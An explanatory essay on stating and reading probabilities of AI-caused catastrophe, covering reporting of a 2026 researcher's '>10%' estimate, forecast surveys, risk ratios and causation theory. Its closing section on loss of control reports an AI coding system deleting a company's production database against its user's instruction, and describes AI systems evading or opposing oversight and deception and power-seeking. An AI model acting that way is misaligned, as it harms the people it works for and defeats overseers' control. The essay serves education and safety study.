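# Stating the probability of catastrophe without implying certainty

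## A warning from September 2026 and the parts of a probability statement

A probabilistic warning says that a harmful event may happen and gives a number or phrase for how probable it is. Geologists issue such warnings about earthquakes, and surgeons issue them about operations. In recent years, researchers who build artificial intelligence (AI) have issued them about the risk that their own work will cause human extinction. These warnings are easy to misread as either predictions of disaster or assurances of safety, and a one-in-ten chance of disaster is far from both. Their meaning depends on a few words, which often change when other people repeat them.

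One such warning reached a very large audience in September 2026. On the 8th, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, announced on the social network X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused both companies of racing towards "self-improving superintelligence", AI that surpasses people and can go on making itself more capable. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, which tries to make AI systems act on the goals and values that people intend, replied publicly. He wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He also said that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have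 a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

*Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) quotes both men. The copy of Coxon's post in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) is time-stamped 12:04 a.m. on 9 September, which is probably why outlets differ on whether the exchange took place on 8 or 9 September. In a follow-up quoted in Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, Hubinger called the risk from present models low. He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems.

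### Five parts

A full statement of probability has five parts: the outcome, the period, the condition under which the probability holds, the probability itself, and whose judgement it is. A plumber who tells a customer "I'd say one in five that this boiler fails before spring if you skip the service" has given all five. Coxon and Hubinger each gave some of them.

| Part | Coxon's thread | Hubinger's posts |
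|---|---|---|
| Outcome | AI kills "us all" | AI kills all humans |
| Period | By the end of the decade | Within the next decade, so until about September 2036 |
| Condition | None | None |
| Probability | No number, only "could" | More than 10% |
| Whose judgement | "The people building AI" | "We" for the possibility, "I personally" for the number |

Hubinger's version is the fuller one, but it has gaps. His ">10%" sets a minimum but no maximum, so it could mean 11% or 70%. He attached no condition to it. In his follow-up he named a cause for concern, but he didn't give the probability that superintelligence arises within ten years or the probability of extinction if it does. He also didn't explain in these posts how he arrived at the figure, or the steps by which a superintelligence would kill everyone. These omissions are unsurprising in a message of a few lines, but they left readers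 and reporters with a good deal to fill in.

### The number and the dates

Some outlets changed nothing of substance. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* kept the "more than", the next decade, and the fact that this was what Hubinger believed. Maxwell quoted the posts word for word, but under a headline with a plain "10%", which turns a lower bound into a point estimate. A similar shift occurred on the BBC's *Newsnight* when Victoria Derbyshire asked Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for his work on machine learning, whether he believed in a "greater than 10% chance". According to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'*, Hinton replied that nobody knows how to estimate it and that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". That figure lies just outside the range Hubinger gave, and Hinton's answer left open whether he would go higher,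 though many viewers will have taken it as an endorsement of Hubinger.

Red Hot Cyber makes a stranger change, reporting that Hubinger thinks "the percentage will exceed 10% within the next decade". The rest of the quotation also differs from the original, probably because it was translated into another language and back. In the original, the decade is the period in which people die, but here it is the period in which the probability rises. Someone could accept the altered sentence and still think extinction by 2036 very unlikely.

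Press reports changed the date more often than the percentage. A columnist in The Irish Times asked why anyone should invest in a pension given a more than 10 per cent chance that all humans die before the next football World Cup, that is, by 2030. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quoted Hubinger exactly, but a few lines later restated his claim as a greater than 10% chance "that AI will destroy us by 2030". Neither Hubinger nor Coxon had joined that percentage to that date. Most likely, the two men's posts were merged, with thePercentage taken from Hubinger and the date from Coxon's "end of the decade". NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?* made the opposite mistake, saying that Coxon had warned of a threat "within the next decade" directly above the quotation in which he wrote "by the end of the decade". The phrases sound alike, but "within the next decade" covers the next ten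 years, while "by the end of the decade" means by about 2030.

A rough calculation shows how much the change of date matters. Suppose, only for illustration, that the yearly chance of extinction, *r*, is constant. A 10% chance over ten years then means 1 − (1 − *r*)¹⁰ = 0.10, so *r* is about 1.05%. Over the roughly 4.3 years from the exchange to the end of 2030, this adds up to about 4.4%. Conversely, a 10% chance by the end of 2030 would imply about 22% over ten years. Moving the date while keeping the 10% therefore more than doubles the implied risk. In Hubinger's case the gap may be wider still, because he ties the danger to systems that do not yet exist, and such a risk presumably falls more heavily on the later years.

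Marcus (2026) objected to the warning in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, whose full title ends "by 2030". The title denies an unqualified prediction that neither post contained. His opening lines are closer to what Coxon had been telling interviewers, that the species "might not be here in five years".

### Whose judgement, and what sort of number

Coxon's sentence about the end of the decade reports what people building AI believe. Marcus, though a critic, valued the thread for that reason, since Coxon had spent three years inside the two companies and could describe common thinking there. Forlini's (2026) headline, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, attributed the belief to Coxon himself, although her article quotes him correctly. Briefly's *Shut It Down* confused Coxon with Hubinger and described Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic,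 as a former employee.

Coxon apparently gave a 10% figure himself on 11 September 2026, so crediting him with it was a mistake only before then. Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, did so on 10 September, though the summary beneath that headline credits Hubinger with the number and gives the right period. The next day, Coxon appeared on a programme of the celebrity news site TMZ. TMZ's *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human* (2026) paraphrases him as believing in a 10% chance of human extinction in the next ten years if AI companies "don't get things in check". The Canadian newspaper L'Express later wrote that Coxon was convinced of a 10% probability within ten years, but left out that condition.

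TMZ also used the phrases "crunch the numbers" and "by his calculations" to describe how Coxon arrived at his belief. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* said that leading researchers "debate and calculate" the risk of extinction. This wording suggests measurement, so it helps to separate two things that a percentage can express.

A probability can be a frequency or a degree of belief. A commuter who was late on 10 of the last 100 working days has a 10% rate of lateness, and anybody with access to the records can check it. On the first morning in a new job, with an unfamiliar route, the same commuter has no record to count but may still think she has about a 10% chance of being late. One way to define that number is to offer her a choice between two equal prizes, one that pays out if she is late and one that pays out if she draws the single marked ticket out of ten. If she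 has no preference, her degree of belief is 10%. This test works better for lateness than for human extinction, because nobody would be left to collect the prize.

Hubinger's figure can only be a degree of belief, because there are no past decades with superintelligent AI in which to count extinctions. His wording, "I personally think", doesn't imply such a count. Shendruk calls the number "a hunch with a percent sign". Financial Express stated that the estimate was Hubinger's personal view and not an official Anthropic forecast. (The same article merged two of his sentences into one and presented the result as a direct quotation.) Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, doubts that such labels help. He thinks most non-technical people, including journalists, will take "10%" from Anthropic's alignment science lead as an expert estimate, although no established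 field has a track record of predicting such events.

Both are right that nobody has measured anything, but the number still has implications. A person who puts extinction within ten years above 10% is committed to putting survival below 90%, and to giving at least as high a probability to any wider outcome that includes extinction, such as AI killing most people. Others can object to those commitments or ask what supports them, though how well such estimates hold up is a separate question. Axios compared the situation to a head of safety at Boeing telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. The comparison is imperfect because aviation risk figures rest on a long record of flights, and Axios notes that inside a laboratory 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. But a passenger who believed that the head of safety sincerely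 held the view would have reason to stay off the aircraft even without such a record.

### Conditions

In her opening sentence, Maxwell also wrote that the 10% chance applies "without proper safeguards", a phrase that does not appear in Hubinger's posts. Adding it turns the figure into a conditional probability.

A conditional probability is the probability of an outcome given that something else is the case. It is written P(outcome | condition), with the vertical bar read as "given". If the commuter is late on 10% of all days but on 60% of the days when the early train fails to run, then P(late) = 10% and P(late | no early train) = 60%. The unconditional P(late) is an average over days with and without the train, weighted by how common each kind of day is. Hubinger's figure is also unconditional, so it should already account for how probable he thinks good safeguards are and how much he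 thinks they would help. Maxwell's version is P(extinction | no proper safeguards) = 10%. Under that version, if safeguards have some chance of arriving and working, the overall probability would have to be below 10%, and so below what Hubinger wrote.

Hubinger's follow-up allows a partial reconstruction. If present models add little, nearly all of his 10% must come from superintelligence, and roughly:

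P(extinction) ≈ P(superintelligence) × P(extinction | superintelligence)

Someone who shares his total and thinks superintelligence has an even chance of arriving within the decade must put the conditional probability above 20%. If they give its arrival one chance in four instead, the conditional probability must exceed 40%. The posts do not show whether Hubinger holds either view. Coxon made a similar but stronger distinction on CNN. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, he said that "right now there's no risk of extinction", because current models are not intelligent enough to outsmart people at that level.

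A few days later, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for giving up the unconditional figure. The Tribune's *Chance that things go wrong* reports that when CNN's Anderson Cooper asked him what percent chance he gave to AI killing all humans, Amodei replied that he used to speak in "unconditional probabilities" because they are easy to express. Hindustan Times' *Could AI kill humans?* gives a fuller account, in which he said that "10%" sounds like a roll of the dice, while the chance of something going wrong depends on the path taken. He said it is very low on the right paths and could be higher than 10% on the wrong ones. He thought going too slowly would also be dangerous, because the wrong people would then be in charge of the technology.

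Some invented figures illustrate Amodei's point. With a 50% chance of each path, a 2% risk on the right one and an 18% risk on the wrong one, the total risk is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 18% = 10%. A 90% chance of the right path with a 5% risk, and a 10% chance of the wrong path with a 55% risk, also gives 10%. Two people can therefore agree on the total and disagree completely about how much the choice of path affects the risk, which is what a government or a company would most want to know. Amodei gave no figure for the risk on either path or for the chance of taking the right one, so readers cannot calculate the percentage Cooper had asked for from his answer.

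The baseline is the probability of the outcome without the cause under discussion. The commuter's employer can use her 10% to judge a new bus timetable only if he knows how often she was late under the old one. Hubinger's figure covers only deaths caused by AI, and the posts contain no estimate of the chance that humanity dies out within the same ten years for some other reason.

### The outcome, and "doom"

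People who work on AI usually call such a figure p(doom), where "p" stands for probability. L'Express, relying on a 2023 *New York Times* article, traces the term to a Boston programmer in 2009 and credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI risk researcher, with popularising it. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* explains it as shorthand for a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. It warns that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Estimates based on different meanings are not directly comparable.

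Three other terms are more exact. Extinction is the death of every human being. A global catastrophe, in the forecasting studies that use the term, is an event that kills a large share of humanity in a short time. The question-and-answer page *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* gives the threshold as at least 10% of the population within five years. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent loss of most of what humanity could have become, and people might survive such a loss indefinitely. Similarly, a family firm may close for good, lose a tenth of its staff in one year and recover, or keep trading under a buyer who never again lets the family decide anything.

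The probability depends heavily on which of these outcomes is meant. The Irish Times cites a study in which superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, gave a 2.1% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by the end of the century. They put the chance of AI-caused extinction over the same period at 0.38%, less than a fifth as high.

Hubinger named his outcome exactly. His colleague Samuel Marks, who leads work at Anthropic on supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, joined in but wrote less precisely of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*. Shendruk defines p(doom) as the probability of human extinction and lists Amodei under it at 10–25%. But the 25% that Amodei gave Axios in 2025 was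 the chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean that anybody dies. That figure and Hubinger's "more than 10%" are for different outcomes, so comparing them doesn't show that Amodei is the more worried of the two.

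## Making a catastrophe more probable and making it certain

Hubinger's ">10%" is a single probability. To claim that something makes a catastrophe more probable takes two, one for a world with the supposed cause and one for a world without it. Write E for the catastrophe and C for the cause. Then C raises the probability of E if

P(E | C) > P(E | not C).

This is a weak condition. A cause meets it by raising the probability of catastrophe from 1% to 2% or from 1% to 99%.

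C is a sufficient cause of E if P(E | C) = 1, so that E is certain given C. It is a necessary cause if P(E | not C) = 0, so that E cannot happen without C. The measles virus is necessary for measles but not sufficient, since most vaccinated people who are exposed to it stay well. A warning of the form "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" means that building it is sufficient for everyone to die. Hubinger's number does not imply this. AI isn't necessary for human extinction either, because a large enough asteroid would also cause it.

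Philosophers once came close to treating every cause as sufficient for its effect. David Hume wrote in 1748 that a cause is an object always followed by its effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) explains why many of his successors gave this up. Smoking causes lung cancer, yet some smokers never develop it, perhaps because people differ in their genes and in what else they breathe, or because nature is partly random. On the probabilistic view, smoking is a cause because smokers are more likely than non-smokers to get lung cancer. J. L. Mackie kept part of the older idea by considering causes together with their background conditions. A short circuit burns a house down only if something flammable is beside it and nobody puts the fire out, but together these may be sufficient. An earlier edition of the encyclopedia entry notes that probabilistic theories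 end up appealing to background conditions in quite a similar way. Someone who says that superintelligence would cause extinction may mean that it would do so under certain conditions, such as wide deployment and no working safeguards. In that case, much of the uncertainty is about whether those conditions will hold.

The verb "cause" can imply that the effect happens. "Jill's smoking caused her cancer" implies that Jill has had cancer. "AI will cause human extinction" implies that extinction will happen, whereas "AI raises the chance of human extinction" does not. But "smoking causes lung cancer" describes a tendency, so a person can accept it while expecting most smokers never to get the disease.

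### Ratios, differences and fractions

Epidemiologists compare the two probabilities in three main ways:

- The risk ratio is RR = P(E | C) / P(E | not C).
- The risk difference is P(E | C) − P(E | not C), in percentage points.
- The attributable fraction is (RR − 1)/RR, the share of the risk under C that exceeds the risk without C.

A ratio alone does not show how large the risk is. A ratio of 2 could mean a rise from one in a million to two in a million, or from 40% to 80%. For example, a swarm of small tremors, like the one before the 2009 earthquake at L'Aquila in Italy, can multiply the chance of a large earthquake many times and still leave that chance low.

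In October 1995, according to the BBC, Britain's Committee on the Safety of Medicines told doctors and pharmacists that "third-generation" contraceptive pills doubled the risk of venous thromboembolism, a blood clot in a deep vein that can kill if it moves to the lungs. A doubled risk means a risk ratio of 2 and an attributable fraction of one half, but neither number measures how likely a woman is to have a clot. If, for illustration, 15 in every 100,000 women on the older pills have a clot in a given year, doubling the risk makes that 30. The risk difference is 15 in 100,000, or 0.015 percentage points, and 99,970 in every 100,000 women on the newer pills have no clot that year.

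*Pill scare*, a journal retrospective, says relative risk should be interpreted correctly but then understates the absolute risk by calling it "infinitely small". By the same illustrative figures, a million women who switched from the older pills to the newer ones would have 150 more clots a year in total.

The ratio also depends on what the newer pills replace. An international case-control study, *Third generation oral contraceptives and risk of venous thromboembolic disorders*, found that women on any contraceptive pill had four times the clot risk of women on none, and that women on third-generation pills had 1.5 times the risk of women on second-generation ones. But a woman who stops taking the pill may become pregnant, and The Conversation's *Don't panic about the pill* points out that pregnancy and birth carry a higher risk of clots than any contraceptive pill.

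How women reacted is less clear than later retellings suggest. The Independent reported that the British Pregnancy Advisory Service found 41% of women stopped taking the pill immediately and 61% did not finish their course. The service provides abortions, so these figures probably describe women who had already become pregnant, not pill users in general. An official statistics study, also covered by The Independent, suggested that perhaps one pill user in twenty had stopped. *The impact of the October 1995 'pill scare' on oral contraceptive use* (1997) found an even smaller effect. It reported that the number of women with a prescription hardly changed and that the main result was a switch from newer to older pills. Women can also become pregnant if they switch pills incorrectly.

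Among women aged 15 to 44, the abortion rate rose from 14.5 per 1,000 in the month of the warning to 16 by the following June, according to The Independent. The BBC reported that the number of abortions rose by 8% over the following year. This does not prove that the warning caused the whole increase, though the researcher who wrote the official study thought it very likely had some effect.

Researchers still disagreed about whether the newer pills doubled the risk of clots. The share of combined-pill users taking them fell from 53% before the warning to 14% after it. If the newer pills doubled the risk, the rate of clots among all combined-pill users should have dropped by about a quarter, since (0.14 × 2 + 0.86) / (0.53 × 2 + 0.47) ≈ 0.75. British general-practice records showed no significant change. Other studies did find a higher risk, and the Guttmacher Institute, which studies reproductive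 health, described the results as conflicting. The women who stopped taking their pills in October 1995 were therefore acting on an uncertain ratio, and the risk was small on any of the estimates.

### Slow and rapid AI progress

Forecasters can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe in each of two imagined worlds, though nobody can count such catastrophes as doctors count clots. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives such estimates from the ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked respondents how probable an AI-related global catastrophe is, again defined as the death of over a tenth of humanity within five years. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers,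 while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

The first two columns of figures below are the median expert's answers, and the rest follows from them by arithmetic.

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Risk ratio | Risk difference | Attributable fraction | Chance of no such catastrophe if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
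| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 | 0.92 points | 92% | 99% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 | 4 points | 80% | 95% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 | 8 points | 80% | 90% |

If progress is rapid, the catastrophe is five times as probable by 2100, rising from 2% to 10%, and the odds are still nine to one against it. The institute describes the increase as roughly fivefold, which fits 2050 and 2100. For 2030 the ratio is 12.5, although the probability is only 1%. Someone who heard only the ratios would probably conclude that 2030 was more dangerous than the later dates.

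The attributable fraction is the easiest of these numbers to misread. It is 80% for 2100, but that doesn't mean an 80% chance of catastrophe. Suppose there are 1,000 worlds with rapid progress and 1,000 otherwise similar worlds with slow progress. On the median figures, 100 of the rapid worlds and 20 of the slow ones suffer an AI catastrophe by 2100. The excess is 80, which is 80% of the 100 catastrophes in the rapid worlds. The fraction leaves out the 900 rapid worlds that have no catastrophe.

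We can attribute 80% of the risk to rapid progress only under some assumptions. The difference between 100 and 20 must be due to the pace of progress and not to something that accompanies it. The slow worlds must also show what would have happened without rapid progress. And for 80% to be the chance that a particular catastrophe would not have happened under slow progress, rapid progress must never prevent a catastrophe. But it might prevent some, for instance by producing a vaccine in time to stop an engineered pandemic. If it saved 10 of the 20 worlds that slow progress would have lost, then 90 of the 100 catastrophes would not have happened under slow progress, and the 80% would be a minimum. The philosopher Ellery Eells used the term "mixed cause" for a factor that raises the probability of an effect in some circumstances and lowers it in others. An AI that both designs pathogens and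 defends against them could well be one.

In the same survey, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked about catastrophes from any cause. With rapid progress, the median expert put the probability of these at 15% by 2100, against 10% for AI-related ones, and attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was roughly 30%. These shares compare AI with every other danger within one scenario, while the 80% compares two scenarios. A newspaper could print 10%, 67% or 80% from this survey, but only the 10% is the probability of an AI catastrophe.

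Rapid progress can correctly be said to raise the risk "five times" or to "double" it, because the first compares rapid progress with slow progress and the second compares it with a forecast that already allows for rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' medians with no scenario assumed as 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 0.1%, 0.88% and 2.4% for the same years. Under rapid progress, the experts' median for 2100 doubles to 10%. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, says that assuming rapid progress roughly doubled the forecasts of both experts and superforecasters. If P(E | C) is higher than P(E | not C), it is also higher than P(E), but the two ratios can differ greatly.

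The medians are not enough to calculate the probability the experts gave to rapid progress. If the slow and rapid worlds were the only ones possible, 5% would be the average of 2% and 10% with a weight of 37.5% on the rapid world. But there are worlds in between, and medians from separate questions need not fit together as one person's probabilities would. Perhaps few of the experts gave an answer for the rapid world that was exactly five times their answer for the slow one. LEAP's earlier results on the scenarios don't provide the probability either. Comments on *Introducing LEAP* describe how the institute corrected its wording after critics objected. The average expert had predicted that 23% of panellists would say, in 2030, that the rapid scenario was the closest match, which is different from giving rapid progress a 23% chance.

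The median expert nevertheless gave a 62% probability, and the median superforecaster 70%, to an AI-driven event before the end of 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The public's figure was 35%. Both expert groups also gave a 50% chance that the event would come by 2035 if it happens at all. If the experts' 62% is right, the unconditional chance by 2035 is about 0.62 × 0.5 = 31%.

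### From a comparison to a cause

The table doesn't establish that slowing AI down would cut the risk by 2100 from 10% to 2%, because one event can make another more probable without causing it. Philosophers working on probabilistic theories of causation recognized this problem early on. When a barometer falls, a storm becomes more probable, but keeping the barometer from falling wouldn't prevent the storm, because low air pressure causes both. Hans Reichenbach, in a book published in 1956, and Patrick Suppes, independently in 1970, dealt with such cases by adding conditions to the inequality. On their account, C causes E if C comes first, C raises the probability of E, and no event at the time of C or before it "screens off" E from C. An event B screens off E from C if, once B is known, C makes no further difference to the probability of E. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,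 air pressure screens off the storm from the barometer's fall in this way.

An arms race between great powers, for example, might play the part of air pressure in the LEAP scenarios, because it could speed up AI and also lead governments to neglect safety and put AI in charge of weapons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk by 2100 is 11% with an arms race and 1% without one, whatever the pace of progress, and that 90% of rapid worlds have an arms race but only 10% of slow ones do. The risk is then 0.9 × 11% + 0.1 × 1% = 10% in rapid worlds and 0.1 × 11% + 0.9 × 1% = 2% in slow worlds. These figures match the experts' medians, even though the pace of progress has no effect on the risk in this model, so a government that slowed its laboratories but stayed in the arms race would not lower the risk.

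The experts probably don't believe that model. In their written reasons, forecasters at both ends of the range said that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. This causal mechanism gives some reason to think that part of the 8 points is an effect of speed, but we can't tell from the comparison how large that part is. In medicine, a trial would settle the matter by assigning people to the treatment at random, so that the two groups differ systematically only in the treatment, but we can't randomly assign worlds to faster or slower progress.

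Confounding can also hide a real cause. Suppose smokers mostly live in the country, and city air is worse for the lungs than smoking. Smokers might then have less lung cancer than non-smokers overall, even though smoking raised the risk both in the country and in the city. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Similarly, if rapid AI progress tended to happen in worlds with unusually capable institutions, comparing rapid and slow worlds would understate the danger of speed.

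The slow scenario is a doubtful baseline for another reason. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this scenario already assumes contested advances, such as household robots, which forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus did not expect until 2032. AI still advances in the slow scenario, so its 2% is not the risk that would remain if development stopped. None of the published ratios compares rapid progress with a halt.

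### Causes that lower the probability of their effects

Even a comparison free of confounding can mislead about causes. In *Do All and Only Causes Raise the Probabilities of Effects?*, Hitchcock discusses an example that Deborah Rosen devised and Suppes presented in 1970. A golfer slices her drive badly to the right, but the ball hits a tree, bounces back and drops into the cup. The slice made a hole-in-one less probable, yet it seems to have caused one.

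Hitchcock answers that there is more than one alternative to a slice. The golfer could have hit the ball squarely, or she could have left her club in the bag. Suppose the chance of a hole-in-one is one in 5,000 from a square hit, one in a million from a slice and zero without a swing. The slice lowered the probability compared with a square hit, and we say that the ball went in despite it. But it raised the probability compared with not swinging, and we say that it caused the hole-in-one. Hitchcock thinks that neither alternative is the objectively correct one, and that a causal claim is true or false only relative to a stated alternative.

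This seems right for the golf ball, and it also fits the earlier figures. The newer pill raised the risk of a clot compared with an older pill but lowered it compared with pregnancy. Likewise, a claim that rapid AI progress raises the risk of catastrophe is incomplete until someone says whether the alternative is slow progress, a halt, or the mixture of possibilities in an ordinary forecast.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a harder case for the simple inequality. Suzy and Billy want to break a bottle with rocks. Billy, the better shot, lets Suzy go first and plans to throw only if she doesn't, though there is a 10% chance that he departs from the plan. Suzy has a 50% chance of hitting the bottle, and Billy has a 90% chance. If Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle breaks with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. If she does, the probability is only 54.5%. Suzy throws, Billy holds back,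 and her rock breaks the bottle, even though her throw had made the bottle less likely to break.

Arguments about which company should build powerful AI sometimes have this structure. Amodei, for example, worries that going too slowly would leave the wrong people in charge. Suppose he is right, and a careful company gets there first to keep out a reckless rival. The company may well have lowered the probability of catastrophe, but if its system then kills a great many people, it has still caused those deaths. Showing that it made a catastrophe less likely does not refute the charge that it caused this one.

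An event can also raise the probability of an outcome that then occurs, yet not be a cause of it. Hitchcock describes two gunmen who fire independently at a Ming vase, each with a 50% chance of hitting it. The first hits and the second misses. The second gunman's shot raised the probability that the vase would be hit from 50% to 75%, but it played no part in the vase being hit. Hitchcock considers this a more serious problem for probabilistic theories than the golf ball example, and he finds none of the replies he examines wholly persuasive.

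David Lewis and Paul Humphreys had hoped to rule such cases out. They held that when chance is really involved, each cause adds to the total probability of the outcome and does nothing more. Humphreys discussed a mouse that develops a tumour after exposure to two carcinogens, each of which raised its risk, and argued that there is no further fact about which one caused the tumour. This is plausible for some cases, such as two people pulling on one rope until it breaks, but the gunmen example shows that it can't hold for all of them. The dispute matters to courts because a chemical may raise the chance of a birth defect that also occurs without it. American law treats whether the chemical caused a particular child's defect as a question with an answer, but Hitchcock notes that this may be a mistake if the process is truly random.

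A warning comes before the event, so it only needs to claim that an action tends to cause harm. A shot that misses a vase doesn't refute the claim that firing at vases tends to break them. Similarly, someone who survives a 10% risk can't conclude from surviving that the 10% estimate was wrong.

### Does a repeated risk become certain?

One argument seems to show that any increase in the probability of a catastrophe makes it certain, because if people run a risk every year, the catastrophe must eventually happen. If the yearly risk *r* never changes, the formula used earlier for Hubinger's ten years gives a probability of 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ over *n* years. At 1% a year, the probability is 63% over a century and 99.3% over five centuries, and it keeps rising towards 100%.

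The argument is correct for a constant risk, but it proves less than it seems to, because it works for every constant risk above zero. At 0.01% a year, the cumulative chance of a catastrophe also approaches certainty, but it takes about 10,000 years to reach 63%. "It is bound to happen eventually" therefore leaves out how soon, which is what most people want to know. Even at 1% a year, the cumulative chance doesn't pass one half until the 69th year.

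Risk ratios also shrink over long periods. If a cause raises a constant annual risk from 0.2% to 1%, the ratio in the first year is 5. Over a century, the cause raises the probability from 18% to 63%, a ratio of 3.5. Over a thousand years, it raises the probability from 86.5% to almost 100%, a ratio of less than 1.2. Over a long enough period, the catastrophe is almost certain with or without the cause, but the cause still makes it happen centuries earlier on average. A risk ratio is therefore incomplete without a stated period, just as a probability is.

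If the risk falls, certainty need not follow. Suppose that it is 10% in the first century, 5% in the second, 2.5% in the third, and so on, halving each time. The chance that the catastrophe never happens is

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 0.81.

If the risk of catastrophe is 10% in the first century and halves every century after that, humanity has about an 81% chance of escaping it forever, even though the risk never reaches zero. As a check, the risks add up to 20% (10% + 5% + 2.5% + …), and the chance that at least one of a set of events happens can't exceed the sum of their separate chances.

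A falling risk does not always keep the probability of catastrophe from tending to 100%. That depends on whether the risks of all future periods add up to a finite total. Suppose the risk is 10% in the first century, then a half, a third and a quarter of that in the next three, and so on. The risk shrinks towards zero, but so slowly that the sum grows without limit, and the probability of catastrophe therefore tends to 100%. Even so, the chance of having escaped is still about 47% after 1,000 centuries.

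The argument also assumes that each year's risk is independent of the last, but some dangers depend mostly on a single fact that nobody knows yet. Suppose there is an even chance that a technology carries a 2% risk every year and an even chance that it carries none. The risk in the first year is 1%, as before. After a century the total is about 43%, compared with 63% for a constant 1% risk, and it can never exceed 50%, because there is an even chance that the technology is safe. Each year without a catastrophe is some evidence that it is. AI resembles this case to the extent that its dangers come from one lasting fact, such as whether a certain alignment method works, rather than from new dangers that arrive with each generation of systems.

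The LEAP medians roughly indicate how experts expect the annual risk to change. With rapid progress, they imply a risk of about 0.2% a year up to 2050 and about 0.1% a year from then to 2100. If the earlier rate continued, the total by 2100 would be about 14%, but the median expert gave 10%. The forecasts end in 2100, so they don't show whether the annual risk keeps falling fast enough for the total to level off.

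## Loss of control and extinction as different outcomes

The LEAP survey defines catastrophe by the number of deaths. Many official documents about AI warn instead of "loss of control", which need not involve any deaths. Roughly, people have lost control of an AI system when they can no longer reliably direct it, correct it or shut it down. They might then regain control, survive without regaining it, or die. How much the probability of losing control differs from the probability of extinction therefore depends partly on what counts as control.

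### What counts as losing control

The International AI Safety Report, in which a large international group of experts reviews the evidence on AI risks, gives a widely used definition of loss of control. The 2025 edition, as quoted by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), defines it as a scenario in which AI systems end up "outside of anyone's control" and people have "no clear path" to regaining it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) keeps the first condition but changes the second, so that regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". The newer wording therefore includes cases where people could regain control, but only with great difficulty and expense. Stix and colleagues, who work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had noticed that the older wording left it unclear whether such cases counted.

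Neither definition mentions deaths or any other harm. The word "anyone's" also excludes any AI that someone still controls, including one that faithfully helps a terrorist kill any number of people.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes a distinction between passive and active loss of control, which comes from the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*. In a passive loss, people hand important decisions to AI systems because they trust the systems or because their competitors are doing the same. In an active loss, AI systems get around human oversight or oppose it, whether by accident or because somebody designed them to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers only active loss in its chapter on the subject and sets passive loss aside in a footnote. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research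 Priorities* (2026) includes both. Two experts with the same view of the future could therefore give different probabilities of "loss of control" if one used the report's definition and the other used the Singapore Consensus's.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The text published as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines loss of control more widely, as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This definition doesn't require the loss to last. The Code lists irreversibility only among the features that can contribute to a risk being "systemic". It requires severity indirectly, because every systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market. It includes deception and power-seeking only as possible sources of the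 risk.

Stix and colleagues argue that some present-day failures fit the Code's wording. They mention an AI coding system that wiped a company's entire production database after its user had told it to change nothing. The user couldn't direct the system reliably, but regaining control was simple, so the failure falls well short of the Safety Report's definition.

They propose a scale with three bands. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and kept the 12 concrete enough for a cost estimate. They then placed these by severity (how many people a scenario affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt).

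- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it fairly easily. The band ends at about $1.4 billion of damage, a threshold adapted from an American assessment of national risks.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage or suffering. People can still contain it, perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is as severe and as permanent as possible, with human extinction as the main example.

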